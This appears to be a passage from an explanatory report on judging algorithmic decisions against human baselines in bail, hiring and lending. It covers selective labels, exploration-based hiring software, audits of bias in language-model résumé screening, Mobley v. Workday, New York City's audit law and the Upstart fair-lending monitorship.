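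In this simulation, the software did better than each of the 25 judges with the most cases, so it would pass whether the comparator was the best of them or the average. The result on race depends more on the comparator. Under the judges, 88.9% of the people in jail were from racial or ethnic minorities, compared with 90.1% under the software, a small gap relative to the sampling error. When the researchers stopped the software from jailing more Black or Hispanic defendants than the judges had, it lost almost none of its advantage. They also found versions that reduced both the minority share of the jail population and the number of missed court dates. A harm cap set at the judges' level would have accepted 88.9% even though the same data showed that a lower share was possible.

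Kleinberg and colleagues also trained software to imitate the judges, jailing first the people whom judges seemed most likely to jail. A 6.6-point increase in the jailing rate cut missed court dates by 13.4% when the software chose whom to jail, compared with 9.9% when the judges chose. The researchers concluded that judges were reacting to details that carried no useful information. The software did better because it was more consistent, but it could still repeat any prejudice that the judges shared.

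The simulations assume that judges always follow the software, but in practice it would only advise them. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases, possibly because judges expected less blame if a released defendant was arrested again. A court therefore needs to compare judges who have the software with judges who don't. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, note that people who override an algorithm may be adding useful knowledge or bringing back their own biases.

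The racial make-up of the jail population also does not show whether the software treats Black and white defendants equally when they would behave the same way if released, because no one can observe how jailed defendants would have behaved. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) develops new statistical tools for this selection problem and applies them to bail.

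### Why disparities may be easier to find in software

Legal scholars often argue that algorithms make discrimination law harder to enforce. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue the opposite. They give three reasons:

- Software is consistent. It applies the same criteria to everyone, so its results are not muddied by one manager's mood or another's fatigue. A language model's answers vary, but its overall pattern stays stable enough to test.
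- Its results are replicable. An investigator can change one detail in an application and run it again. The investigator can also remove a variable, retrain the software and measure whether the disparity shrinks, which is how one would look for a less discriminatory alternative.
- It is "flat", by which they mean that it is a single process with defined inputs and outputs. A manager's decision mixes stated criteria with habit, office culture and unconscious bias, and nobody can easily separate them.

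Two American cases illustrate the difference. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that about 1.5 million women could not sue together because thousands of managers had used their own discretion, and it found no common practice. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in 2025 described an AI screening system as a "unified policy" and gave preliminary approval for a nationwide collective action.

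Kim and Eisler acknowledge that there have not been many successful lawsuits. Rejected applicants may not know that software screened them, and they see only their own result, not the pass rates for men and women. Kim and Eisler therefore want the law to allow testing with fictitious applicants, require employers to report outcomes by group, and let regulators audit aggregate results. Even then, a company that corrects a disparity may have to take race or sex into account, which the Constitution or civil rights law may restrict.

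If people are harder to audit than software, the human baseline has a practical weakness. An employer that never recorded its recruiters' decisions by sex does not know what pass rates for men and women its new software has to match. This difficulty is a good reason to consider replacing people with software, but it also makes "no worse than people" hard to verify. An employer that relies on an average accuracy score may never run the tests that software makes possible.

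### One pattern applied to everyone

Kim and Eisler also warn that software may standardise organisations' criteria and spread them widely. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If their recruiters' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in 10 million. If all ten use the same software and it gives the same answer each time, all ten reject the same one in five qualified applicants. The average error rate is 20% in both cases, so the software still counts as "no worse" than the recruiters, even though it shuts some people out of every job.

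Recruiters often share prejudices, so the actual chance of rejection by all ten would be much higher than one in 10 million. But Kim and Eisler recount a real case, *Mobley*, in which the plaintiff applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected for all of them.

Scale also has an advantage, because one correction to the software could help applicants at all ten employers, whereas retraining hundreds of recruiters is slow and may not work. But a "no worse" rule gives the vendor no reason to correct the software.

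### Sunstein on existing distributions

The average standard of human decisions can be unjust even if every recruiter or judge applies it consistently. In *The Partial Constitution*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a general argument against treating current arrangements as neutral. He criticises the US Supreme Court for using the status quo as the baseline when it judges what government may do or fail to do. Laws that leave the existing distribution of wealth and opportunity alone then tend to survive, even though leaving it alone is also a choice.

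Sunstein had earlier drawn the idea from the years between 1905 and 1937, when the Court struck down minimum-wage and maximum-hours laws. In his account, the judges saw the distribution that markets produced under the common law as natural. But that distribution depended on legal rules about property and contracts, so government had helped to shape it from the start.

In *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, Bernstein disputes the claims that the judges considered the common law part of nature and that they wanted to protect the existing distribution. Sunstein's *Reply* (2003) concedes that the original article was not legal history, but calls Bernstein's account incomplete. The philosophical point does not depend on what those judges believed.

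Sunstein's argument also applies to a "no worse" rule. An employer's pass rates for men and women result partly from its earlier decisions about where to advertise and whom to promote. If it calls new software neutral because the software reproduces those rates, it treats the results of its own decisions as natural. Sunstein's argument removes this presumption in favour of the baseline, but it does not prove that a particular baseline is unjust or supply another one. Somebody still has to choose the baseline, and Sunstein's critics worry about giving judges that power at the expense of voters.

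### The reversal test

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) offers a way to check whether people prefer the status quo for good reasons. It first presents evidence that people often favour an option merely because they already have it. In one survey, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In that other group, 58.3% kept their service and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

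The reversal test applies when someone objects to changing a quantity in one direction. If a change in the opposite direction would also be bad, the objector has to explain why the present value is better than those on either side. Few values can be better than all those near them, so it would be a coincidence if the current one were. An objector who can't give such an explanation may be biased towards the status quo.

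Suppose an employer's screening software deducts points for gaps in employment, which lowers women's pass rate. If the employer refuses to reduce the deduction but wouldn't want to increase it either, it should explain why the current deduction is right.

The employer may have a good answer. It could reply that it has adjusted the deduction over many years. Bostrom and Ord consider a similar argument, that evolution has already tuned human traits, and object that evolution selects for reproduction rather than a good life. The employer's adjustments may likewise have served its own convenience rather than the applicants.

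Another possible answer is that change is expensive. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the United States, where the metric system may be better but not worth the cost of switching. They reply that people tend to exaggerate such costs, which are paid once, while the benefits of improving human intelligence would be permanent. That reply is weaker for software. If a new system costs $2 million to install and brings benefits worth $500,000 a year, the employer needs four years to recover the cost but may replace the system after three.

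They designed a second version, the double reversal test, to account for such costs. In their example, a poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and a safe treatment can permanently offset the damage. Most people would use it. Years later the poison disappears, and intelligence will rise above its original level unless someone intervenes. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that there is a strong case for using the treatment even if there had never been a poison.

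For the employer, the equivalent of the poison might be a fault in its records that exaggerates employment gaps. The employer reduces the deduction to compensate, and later the fault disappears. If the employer would then keep the smaller deduction, that is a reason to reduce it today. The comparison is not exact, because by the time the fault disappears, the employer has paid for the change and knows that it causes no technical problems. It could reasonably keep a change that it would not have made without the fault. The double test accounts for the cost of keeping the new level, but not fully for the cost and risk of changing to it.

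Risk is the most serious objection to changing a system that works tolerably well. Bostrom and Ord answer that change can also bring unexpected gains, so uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses are larger. Suppose a hospital is considering a new tool that has a 90% chance of preventing 10 serious errors a year and a 10% chance of causing 60. The tool would be expected to prevent 9 − 6 = 3 errors a year. If the chance of failure were 20%, it would be expected to add 12 − 8 = 4 errors a year, and the hospital should keep its current system for now. A small trial could show which estimate is right, so the risk does not justify keeping the current system permanently.

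The test has limits. Bostrom and Ord note that if someone has an average level of welfare, raising or lowering it makes society less equal, so the current level is best for equality. In the same way, if equally qualified men and women already pass at equal rates, an employer can reasonably object to moving the women's rate in either direction. An employer that passes 60% of the men and 45% of the women cannot reasonably make that objection. Clarke (2016) argues that the test applies to fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord believe, and that defenders of the status quo have another way to meet the burden of proof.

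The test also needs a quantity that can go up or down. A court that replaces judges with software changes many things at once, and the change has no obvious opposite. The test is more useful for a setting inside a system, such as the cut-off score for a loan or the number of points deducted for a gap in employment.

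## Hiring: the current system decides whose performance is seen

To compare new screening software with its recruiters, an employer needs to know how well the people each would choose would perform in the job. It has performance records for the people its recruiters hired but none for the people they turned away. This is the problem of selective labels, which lenders and bail researchers also face.

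An invented example shows how the gap affects a "no worse" test. A firm gets 1,000 applications for 100 jobs and counts a hire as a success if the person gets a good review after a year. The last column shows how many applicants would have succeeded if the firm had hired everyone, a number nobody would know in practice.

| Applicants | Applied | Hired | Succeeded | Would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
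| With a degree | 600 | 98 | 59 | 360 (60%) |
| No degree, but experience of similar work | 100 | 2 | 1 | 80 (80%) |
| No degree and no experience | 300 | 0 | unknown | 90 (30%) |

The recruiters' choices succeed 60% of the time. The firm then develops its software:

1. It trains the software on the 100 reviews it has. Graduates succeeded 60% of the time and experienced non-graduates 50%, so the software learns to prefer graduates.
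2. It tests the software on the same records. The software would have picked the 98 graduates, of whom 59 succeeded (60.2%), against 60% for the recruiters.
3. It concludes, correctly, that the software is no worse than the recruiters, and starts using it.
4. The following year it hires only graduates, so the new records contain no non-graduates at all.

If the firm had hired the 100 experienced non-graduates, 80 would have succeeded. But its evidence about them comes from only two people, one of whom succeeded, which is compatible with any true success rate from about 1% to 99%. Rival software that preferred them would fail a non-inferiority test. Even if the recruiters kept hiring two a year, the firm would need 15 years to collect 30 reviews, roughly the number needed to show that a group with an 80% success rate does better than 60%. Holding back some records for testing doesn't help,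 because they describe the same 100 hires.

### What screening software learns from

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) describes two common shortcuts developers use to fill the gap. Some train software to predict whom the recruiters would interview, and others count everyone the recruiters did not interview as unsuitable. Both treat a rejection as evidence against the applicant. If the firm in the example counted its rejected applicants as failures, the failures would include 398 more non-graduates, 169 of whom would have done the job well.

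The best-known case is Amazon's abandoned résumé tool, which penalised women. Amazon trained it on ten years of résumés from a mostly male workforce, according to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*. A line such as "captain of women's crew team" counted against an applicant. If a developer measures accuracy by agreement with past hiring, a penalty like this can make the software look more accurate.

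The vendor pymetrics had applicants play online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, it trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. Applicants therefore did well if they played like the existing staff.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines the results of about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics scored between 2018 and 2022, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, an adverse impact ratio of 0.90. But although pymetrics aimed to remove bias from every model, 10.6% of the individual positions with enough data had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. These positions received about 26% of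 all applications from Black candidates. The equivalent figure for Asian candidates was about 15%.

The study shows how a vendor could pass a harm cap on its pooled figures while failing it for some of its clients' positions. It doesn't show that training on current employees caused the gaps, because it has no comparison with models trained another way. It also doesn't test whether the games predict job performance.

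The same data help assess the risk that one vendor's software will shut people out everywhere. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendations, more than independent decisions would produce. In an earlier experiment, researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies and found a rate of total rejection close to what independent decisions would produce. Applying more widely helps, as Bommasani and colleagues found when they had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. But someone who is rejected everywhere they actually apply creates no performance record at any of those employers, so none of them can discover that rejecting that person was a mistake.

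### An algorithm that values learning

Li and colleagues tested whether hiring software could choose better if it sometimes selected applicants in order to learn about them. They used 88,666 applications for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science, submitted to a Fortune 500 company between January 2016 and April 2019. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and about 10% of the interviews led to a hire. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants but under 5% of hires.

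The researchers used the interviews from 2016 and 2017 to train two programs to estimate the chance that an applicant, if interviewed, would receive and accept an offer. Each program then chose from the 39,947 later applications, filling as many interview places as the recruiters had.

The conventional program chose the applicants with the highest estimates. Many firms train such a program once and leave it unchanged, but Li and colleagues retrained theirs after every 100 applicants. The program could therefore learn from its earlier choices, but it never chose an applicant in order to improve its estimates.

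The exploration program gave a bonus to applicants it knew little about:

score = estimated chance of being hired + 1.96 × B

B measures how unusual an applicant is compared with the people in the training data:

B = √[(x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)]

Here x is the applicant's list of characteristics, x̄ is the average, and V records how much past candidates varied on each characteristic. A characteristic that few of them had, such as an uncommon degree, raises B a lot. Suppose one applicant has an estimate of 30% and a B of 2 points, while another has an estimate of 25% and a B of 8 points. Their scores are 33.9 and 40.7, so the second gets the interview. As the program sees more applicants like the second, B shrinks and the score depends more on how those applicants actually did.

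Both programs often chose people whom the recruiters had not interviewed, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have done. They first looked at applicants who did get interviews. Those with high scores from either program were more likely to be hired, while the recruiters' apparent preferences had almost no relation to who was hired. That comparison could be unfair to the recruiters, who may already have rejected the worst applicants.

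To represent all applicants, the researchers gave more weight to interviewees whose profiles recruiters rarely chose. If recruiters interviewed one in 20 applicants with a certain profile, each interviewee would stand for 20 applicants. This works only if recruiters sometimes interviewed the kinds of people the programs favoured. They did, whereas the Dane County bail table had never recommended release for some kinds of defendant. The method also requires that recruiters did not base their choices on useful information missing from the data. That is plausible, because they never met the applicants and saw largely the same standardised information as the researchers.

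The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, which made it possible to test whether recruiters had useful hidden information. If they did, the people chosen by the strictest recruiters should have done better at interview than those chosen by lenient recruiters, but they did no better. Among applicants who got an interview only because they had a lenient recruiter, those with high scores from either program were more likely to be hired.

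| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic share of interviews | Women's share | Estimated hires per 100 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10 |
| Conventional program | 4.2% | 41% | 32 |
| Exploration program | 24.3% | 38% | 27 |

Both programs would pass a performance floor set at the recruiters' 10 hires, even though the conventional program more than halves the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees. Only the exploration program would pass a harm cap limiting how far that share could fall. The order of adoption also matters, because if the company had installed the conventional program first and used its 32 hires as the floor, the exploration program would fail unless the rule allowed a margin of at least five hires per 100.

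The researchers also tried a quota, which made the conventional program's choices match the racial mix of the applicants. The program's estimated yield fell to about 10 hires per 100 interviews, no better than the recruiters' yield. They think it fell because the quota applied to each batch of 100 applicants, but strong minority candidates did not arrive at a steady rate.

A simulation by Li and colleagues shows the value of exploration most directly. It assumed that Black applicants became steadily stronger during 2018, until every one of them would be hired if interviewed. The exploration program quickly shifted towards selecting almost only Black applicants. The conventional program shifted much more slowly, because it rarely selected for interview the people who would have shown that its estimates were out of date. When the researchers made a group's quality fall instead, the exploration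 program sharply reduced the number it selected from that group.

But in the real data, neither program visibly learned anything over the 16 months. The study is good evidence that this company could have chosen better than its recruiters did, but weaker evidence that it learned anything from exploration. The exploration program could learn only from people whom the recruiters had also interviewed. If it selected 50 theatre graduates and the company had interviewed five of them, it got results for only those five. A live trial might turn out differently.

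The outcome measure is also limited because "success" meant being hired by the company's own managers, so any bias in their interviews became part of what the programs were trained to predict. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had job performance ratings. In that small group, the people recruiters preferred were, if anything, less likely to get a top rating, and there was no sign that using the programs' scores would sacrifice performance. But this group, again, included only people the company had hired.

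### Language models as recruiters

Employers can now ask a general-purpose language model to read résumés without training it on their own hiring records. Such a model won't necessarily repeat one firm's past choices, but the text it learned from may contain the prejudices of many employers.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of candidates who differed only in whether their names were typical of Black or white Americans. Each model judged about 24,000 pairs, deciding whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points in the field experiment with 108 companies. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, and four showed no reliable difference. Most of the later models also favoured women, though GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026,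 showed no reliable gap by race or sex.

The results for pay are less encouraging. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés with identical work histories. They asked five models, some of them several years old, to estimate salaries as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. In both roles, every model gave the male versions estimates that were about 1% to 3% higher on average. Part of the gap came from wording, since the researchers described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". When they used the same wording for both, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models tested as ordinary recruiters, but in only one of the four as senior experts. An employer that checked only interview invitations could miss this gap in salary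 estimates.

Newer models mostly do not reproduce the old pattern of name bias, but many show a smaller or opposite bias instead. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) also found in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that models choose equally qualified candidates from different groups at different rates, sometimes favouring historically marginalised groups. A harm cap that counted only losses to women and Black applicants would miss bias in the other direction.

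Because these audits change the applicant's apparent identity and keep the qualifications fixed, they don't show whether a model wrongly rejects people with unusual careers, such as the experienced non-graduates in the example. To find that out, an employer has to hire some of them and see how they perform.

Two field experiments did something close to this by changing how employers gather information about applicants. In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 37,000 applicants for junior developer jobs to an AI-run video interview or ordinary résumé screening. Of the candidates who advanced from the AI interview, 54% passed the final interview with a human, compared with 34% of those who advanced from résumé screening. The AI tended to choose younger people with fewer credentials. These results suggest that résumé screening had been missing capable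 applicants, though a preference for younger people may create a new disparity.

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, left all the decisions to human recruiters and varied only who conducted the interview. Among 70,000 applicants, AI-led interviews increased job offers by 12%, contrary to professional recruiters' predictions. But getting an interview or an offer does not show how well someone does the job. In a registered trial, *AI Integration in Hiring*, researchers plan to collect reviews of the people hired through each route after three, six and 12 months, along with retention and diversity figures.

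### What a challenger has to prove

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act is the main federal law against job discrimination. Once an employer has shown that its screening software is job-related, the applicant must identify a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the employer's needs.

Selective labels make this harder. Suppose the software in the example passes fewer Black applicants because fewer of them have degrees, and an applicant proposes counting experience instead. The employer can reply that it has no proof this works, and only two people in its records could provide any. The employer's own past decisions caused this lack of evidence, but it still weakens the applicant's case.

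The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights argues that alternatives are usually available, because developers can almost always build several equally accurate models for the same task. Lawsuits also give applicants access to company records, which they could use to search for an alternative. This answer works well where the records already contain the evidence, but it helps less when the alternative does better on people the employer has always rejected. The reweighting methods of Li and colleagues can help if the employer interviewed at least a few of those people. How much accuracy an employer must give up for a fairer model is a separate dispute and has gone further in lending.

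Federal agencies are now less likely to bring such cases. Besides the EEOC's planned withdrawal of its guidelines, Executive Order 14281 of 2025 put disparate impact liability itself under scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues describe the order's eventual effect on employment policy as unclear. The order does not repeal Title VII, so applicants can still sue.

### *Mobley v. Workday* and New York City's audit law

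Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, brought the most important private case, *Mobley v. Workday*, in 2023. In 2024 the judge dismissed the claim that Workday discriminated intentionally but let the disparate impact claims continue. She held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that she rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates, but accepted that employers may have delegated to it their usual job of rejecting and advancing applicants.

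The age claim became a collective action in 2025, after the plaintiffs met what Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls a low bar. More than 15,000 people have joined. HR Dive reports that Workday argues the federal age discrimination law doesn't allow job applicants to bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts share that view. In June 2026 the judge also allowed claims under California law, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026).

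On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age collective and to refuse class status for the plaintiffs' other claims. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers make the decisions, that each customer chooses which features to switch on, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the collective. If employers configure the software very differently, a single verdict for everyone would be hard to justify. But the applicants need records held by Workday and its customers to prove that a program scored them.

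The hearing is set for March 9, 2027. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminates, so the case has not required Workday to improve it. If the plaintiffs win, the court could order Workday to do so, and that possibility gives vendors a reason to look for better models now.

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit and publish a summary of the results. The audit reports an impact ratio, which compares each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6, keep the software, and report 0.6 again the next year. The law's value therefore depends on whether applicants, journalists or lawyers act on the figures.

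They may have little to act on, because employers have considerable freedom to decide that the law does not cover their software. Bommasani and colleagues also point out that the official guidance does not address the difference between pooled results and results for each position. Pooled figures would have made the pymetrics models look acceptable. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that fines can reach $1,500 a day for each violation, but that a state audit in December 2025 criticised the law's enforcement. Mills also describes a Connecticut law, in effect since October 2026, that stops employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. That law preserves liability for discrimination but does not impose a general duty to find better software.

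Title VII is the only one of these federal and city rules that can force an employer to adopt a fairer method, and only after a challenger has won. None of them requires an employer to collect data on the people it normally rejects.

### The cost and legality of exploration

An employer could collect that data voluntarily. Suppose the firm in the example gives 10 of its 100 jobs each year to experienced non-graduates. On average eight would succeed, compared with six if it had hired graduates, so the firm would gain two good employees a year while collecting the data. After three years it would have 30 reviews. If 24 were successes, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the group's success rate would be about 61%, just above the graduates' 60%. If the firm instead gave the 10 jobs to people with neither a degree nor experience, on average three would succeed, and it would have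 three fewer good employees a year than if it had hired graduates. The firm can't know beforehand which group will do better than graduates.

An employer risks much less by exploring at the interview stage than at the hiring stage, because a bad choice wastes only a few hours of interviewers' time. Li and colleagues' exploration program still produced an estimated 17 more hires per 100 interviews than the recruiters did. But interviews show only who impresses the interviewers, so an employer has to hire some of these candidates to learn how they perform in the job.

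Kuhnen and Oyer, in *Exploration for Human Capital*, studied the job market for business school graduates and found that uncertainty about a candidate's fit discourages hiring, especially at firms where dismissing and replacing people is expensive. The firms valued probationary arrangements that let them learn more before making a permanent offer. Internships and trial contracts make trying out a candidate cheaper for the employer by moving part of the risk to the worker, who might give up a secure job for a trial that ends after three months. Paying well for the trial, or guaranteeing a minimum period, would share that risk more fairly.

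Each exploratory interview also takes a place from another applicant. In the study, the exploration program reduced the Asian share of interviews from 57% to 43% and left the white share almost unchanged. White applicants already received more than their share of interviews, with 34% of the places and 29% of the applications, so the reduction did not fall on the group that current practice favoured most.

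The original program is also legally risky. It used race, ethnicity and sex both to predict who would be hired and to calculate the bonus, so an applicant's race could change their score. Title VII forbids employers to treat applicants differently because of race, whichever group benefits. Li and colleagues therefore tested a version without these characteristics. The Black and Hispanic share of interviews fell from 24% to 14%, still above the roughly 10% among applicants the recruiters chose, and the yield fell only slightly. The Asian share rose to 63% and the white share fell to 23%. This version is easier to defend in court, although other information, such as where someone studied, can still stand in for race.

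An employer could avoid the problem more simply with a lottery, reserving a few interviews for applicants chosen at random from those who meet the basic requirements. It would know each applicant's exact chance of being picked, so its estimates would not depend on guesses about what recruiters had noticed. The employer would learn more slowly from a lottery than from a program that seeks out unfamiliar candidates, and most of the lottery interviews may go to kinds of people it already knows well.

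A margin leaves room for exploration, as with the lender's random approvals. If the margin were three successful hires per 100, the firm in the example could give 10 jobs a year to the people it knows least about and stay within it, even if they turned out to be its weakest group.

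## Lending: when a fairer model must match the current model's accuracy

Lenders have the same selective-labels problem as employers, but the best-documented dispute over a fairer lending model was about how much accuracy, if any, a lender must give up to reduce a disparity. The dispute involved Upstart, whose AI model helps American banks decide who gets a personal loan and at what interest rate.

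By 2020 the model used more than 800 variables, including some about applicants' education. In February of that year the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that applicants from historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges paid more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. In December it agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to appoint the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024.

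Before testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' average income. It also adjusted the income figures so that minority-serving colleges had the same average as the rest. The monitor tested only the changed model, so nobody knows how much these steps helped.

### Better than a traditional model

In 2017 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gave Upstart a "no-action letter", which said that the bureau's staff did not intend to pursue the company over its model under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In return, Upstart had to report how its model compared with a hypothetical traditional one. In its 2020 application for a new letter, Upstart reported that its model had approved 27% more applicants than the traditional one would have in 2018 and 44% more in 2019, with average interest rates 3.57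 and 4.79 percentage points lower in those years.

Those would be large benefits for borrowers. But Upstart itself designed the traditional model, using its own approximation of the factors in simple lending rules. The CFPB's *An update on credit access and the Bureau’s first No-Action Letter* says that the regulator did not replicate the results.

The comparison also gives little information about disparities. According to the CFPB's account of the early results, approvals rose by 23% to 29% in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested. Gains this even barely change the adverse impact ratio. Suppose the traditional model approved one group at 0.85 times the rate of another. If the first group gained 23% and the second 29%, the ratio would fall to 0.81. With the gains reversed, it would rise to 0.89. Approval rates can therefore rise for every group while most of the gap remains.

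The no-action letter also required Upstart to tell the CFPB about significant changes to its model before making them. In April 2022, Upstart told the CFPB it wanted to add many new variables. The CFPB said it needed time to review them, and Upstart asked the agency to end the letter so that the company could change the model without approval.

### Why the monitor used 0.90

The monitor compared groups with each other instead of comparing Upstart with a traditional lender. It searched for alternatives if a group's approval rate was below 90% of the comparison group's and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. It used a separate measure for interest rates, and no group's disparity was large enough to start a search.

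A ratio of 0.90 is stricter than the 0.80 long used in hiring. In its second report, Relman Colfax argued that the stricter ratio makes sense for an automated model, because a developer can change the inputs and measure the effect on both accuracy and disparity. The effect of changing an employer's interview is harder to predict.

The threshold also prevents small losses from blocking large gains. In the monitor's hypothetical example, an alternative model raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. A lender would have to reject this model if no group's ratio could fall at all. The monitor's rule allows it because the ratio for women stays well above 0.90.

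Lenders usually don't know the race of people who apply for personal loans, so Upstart estimated it from surnames and addresses. These estimates are too unreliable for Native American and multiracial applicants, and the monitor left both groups out, so a disparity affecting them could have gone unnoticed.

Black applicants' approval ratio was below 0.90 in each of the three quarters examined in 2021 and 2022. The public reports omit the exact ratios to protect commercial information. The monitor did not treat the disparity as proof of a legal violation, and noted that it is not unusual for a credit model to show a disparity for at least one group. Its method still required a search for fairer alternatives in response to the finding.

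### How the monitor searched

The monitor tried many subsets of the variables Upstart already used. For each one, it adjusted the settings that control how the model learns, retrained the model, and measured its accuracy and disparities. It did not collect new data or change what the model predicted.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), the third report, sets these limits on an acceptable alternative:

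- It must not perform meaningfully worse than the current model.
- It must pass the usual checks for managing model risk.
- It must not push another protected group below 0.90, or significantly worsen the ratio of a group already below it.
- It must not become meaningfully less accurate for another protected group.

Most of these requirements are harm caps, which keep the improvement from making other groups worse off. The performance requirement is a floor, and it caused the dispute.

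### The Uncertainty Interval

Upstart measures accuracy with a confidential "Error Metric", which covers both defaults and early repayment, and a lower value is better. To calculate it, the company divides its loan records into several equal parts, trains the model on all but one, and tests it on the remaining part. It repeats this until it has tested on every part, then averages the results.

The average would differ somewhat on other records. Using five parts, the monitor estimated a standard error of 10 points, so a new average had about a 68% chance of falling within 10 points of the reported one and a 95% chance of falling within 20. The monitor called these ranges Uncertainty Intervals and chose the narrower one as its limit, so an alternative model was acceptable on performance if its average error was no more than 10 points higher than the current model's.

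The argument was that Upstart had deployed its model knowing that the error might turn out 10 points higher. If that performance met the company's needs, a fairer model likely to perform in the same range should too.

Two of the alternatives show what was at stake:

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in average error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Within the 10-point limit? | Yes | No |
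| Approval ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants | Improved | Improved more |
| Accepted loan offers | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Model 4 would have brought every tested group to at least 0.90, but the monitor rejected it because its error was larger. The monitor thought a court would probably consider Model 2 good enough.

The profit estimates assume that the current model's predictions are exactly right, which the monitor knew to be false. A check on older loans suggested that all three models predicted too many defaults, though Model 4 overpredicted the least. The estimates also leave out profits from people whom the current model wrongly refuses.

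Model 2 was as good as the current model at identifying defaulters at every level of risk. Since the Error Metric also covers early repayment, much of Model 2's extra error may have come from predicting when people would pay off their loans, not whether they would. Timing matters to investors, who earn less interest when a borrower repays early, but early repayment is a weaker reason than default to refuse someone a loan.

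The monitor also tested whether a small loss of accuracy lasts. It trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same years but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, where it did better on two of the five parts of the data. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because it covers a single quarter and the monitor had used later records, including some from the test period, to choose which variables to drop.

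Upstart updated its model before the monitor had finished, so the monitor never formally recommended Model 2. The monitor asked the company to apply the same method to future versions.

### The impasse

Upstart refused to adopt the 10-point limit. Its preferred method compares the two models on the same test data and looks directly at the difference. Invented figures show why the two methods can disagree:

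| Test data | Current model's error | Alternative's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 470 | 474 | +4 |
| Part 2 | 485 | 491 | +6 |
| Part 3 | 500 | 505 | +5 |
| Part 4 | 515 | 519 | +4 |
| Part 5 | 530 | 536 | +6 |
| Average | 500 | 505 | +5 |
| Standard error | 10.6 | 10.8 | 0.4 |

The monitor would accept the alternative, because 505 is well within 10.6 points of 500. Upstart would conclude that the alternative is reliably worse, because its error is higher on every part. Both models' errors vary a lot from part to part, but they rise and fall together because loans that are hard for one model are hard for the other.

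Upstart's method measures the difference better. The monitor's limit also depends on how noisy the test is, not on how much a loss of accuracy costs. The interval shrank from about 10 points to about 5 when the monitor estimated it for the 15 or more parts that Upstart uses in its own tests, although the monitor considered 5 too narrow. Model 2 still passed, by 0.2 points. With more data, the same model could have failed even though its performance hadn't changed.

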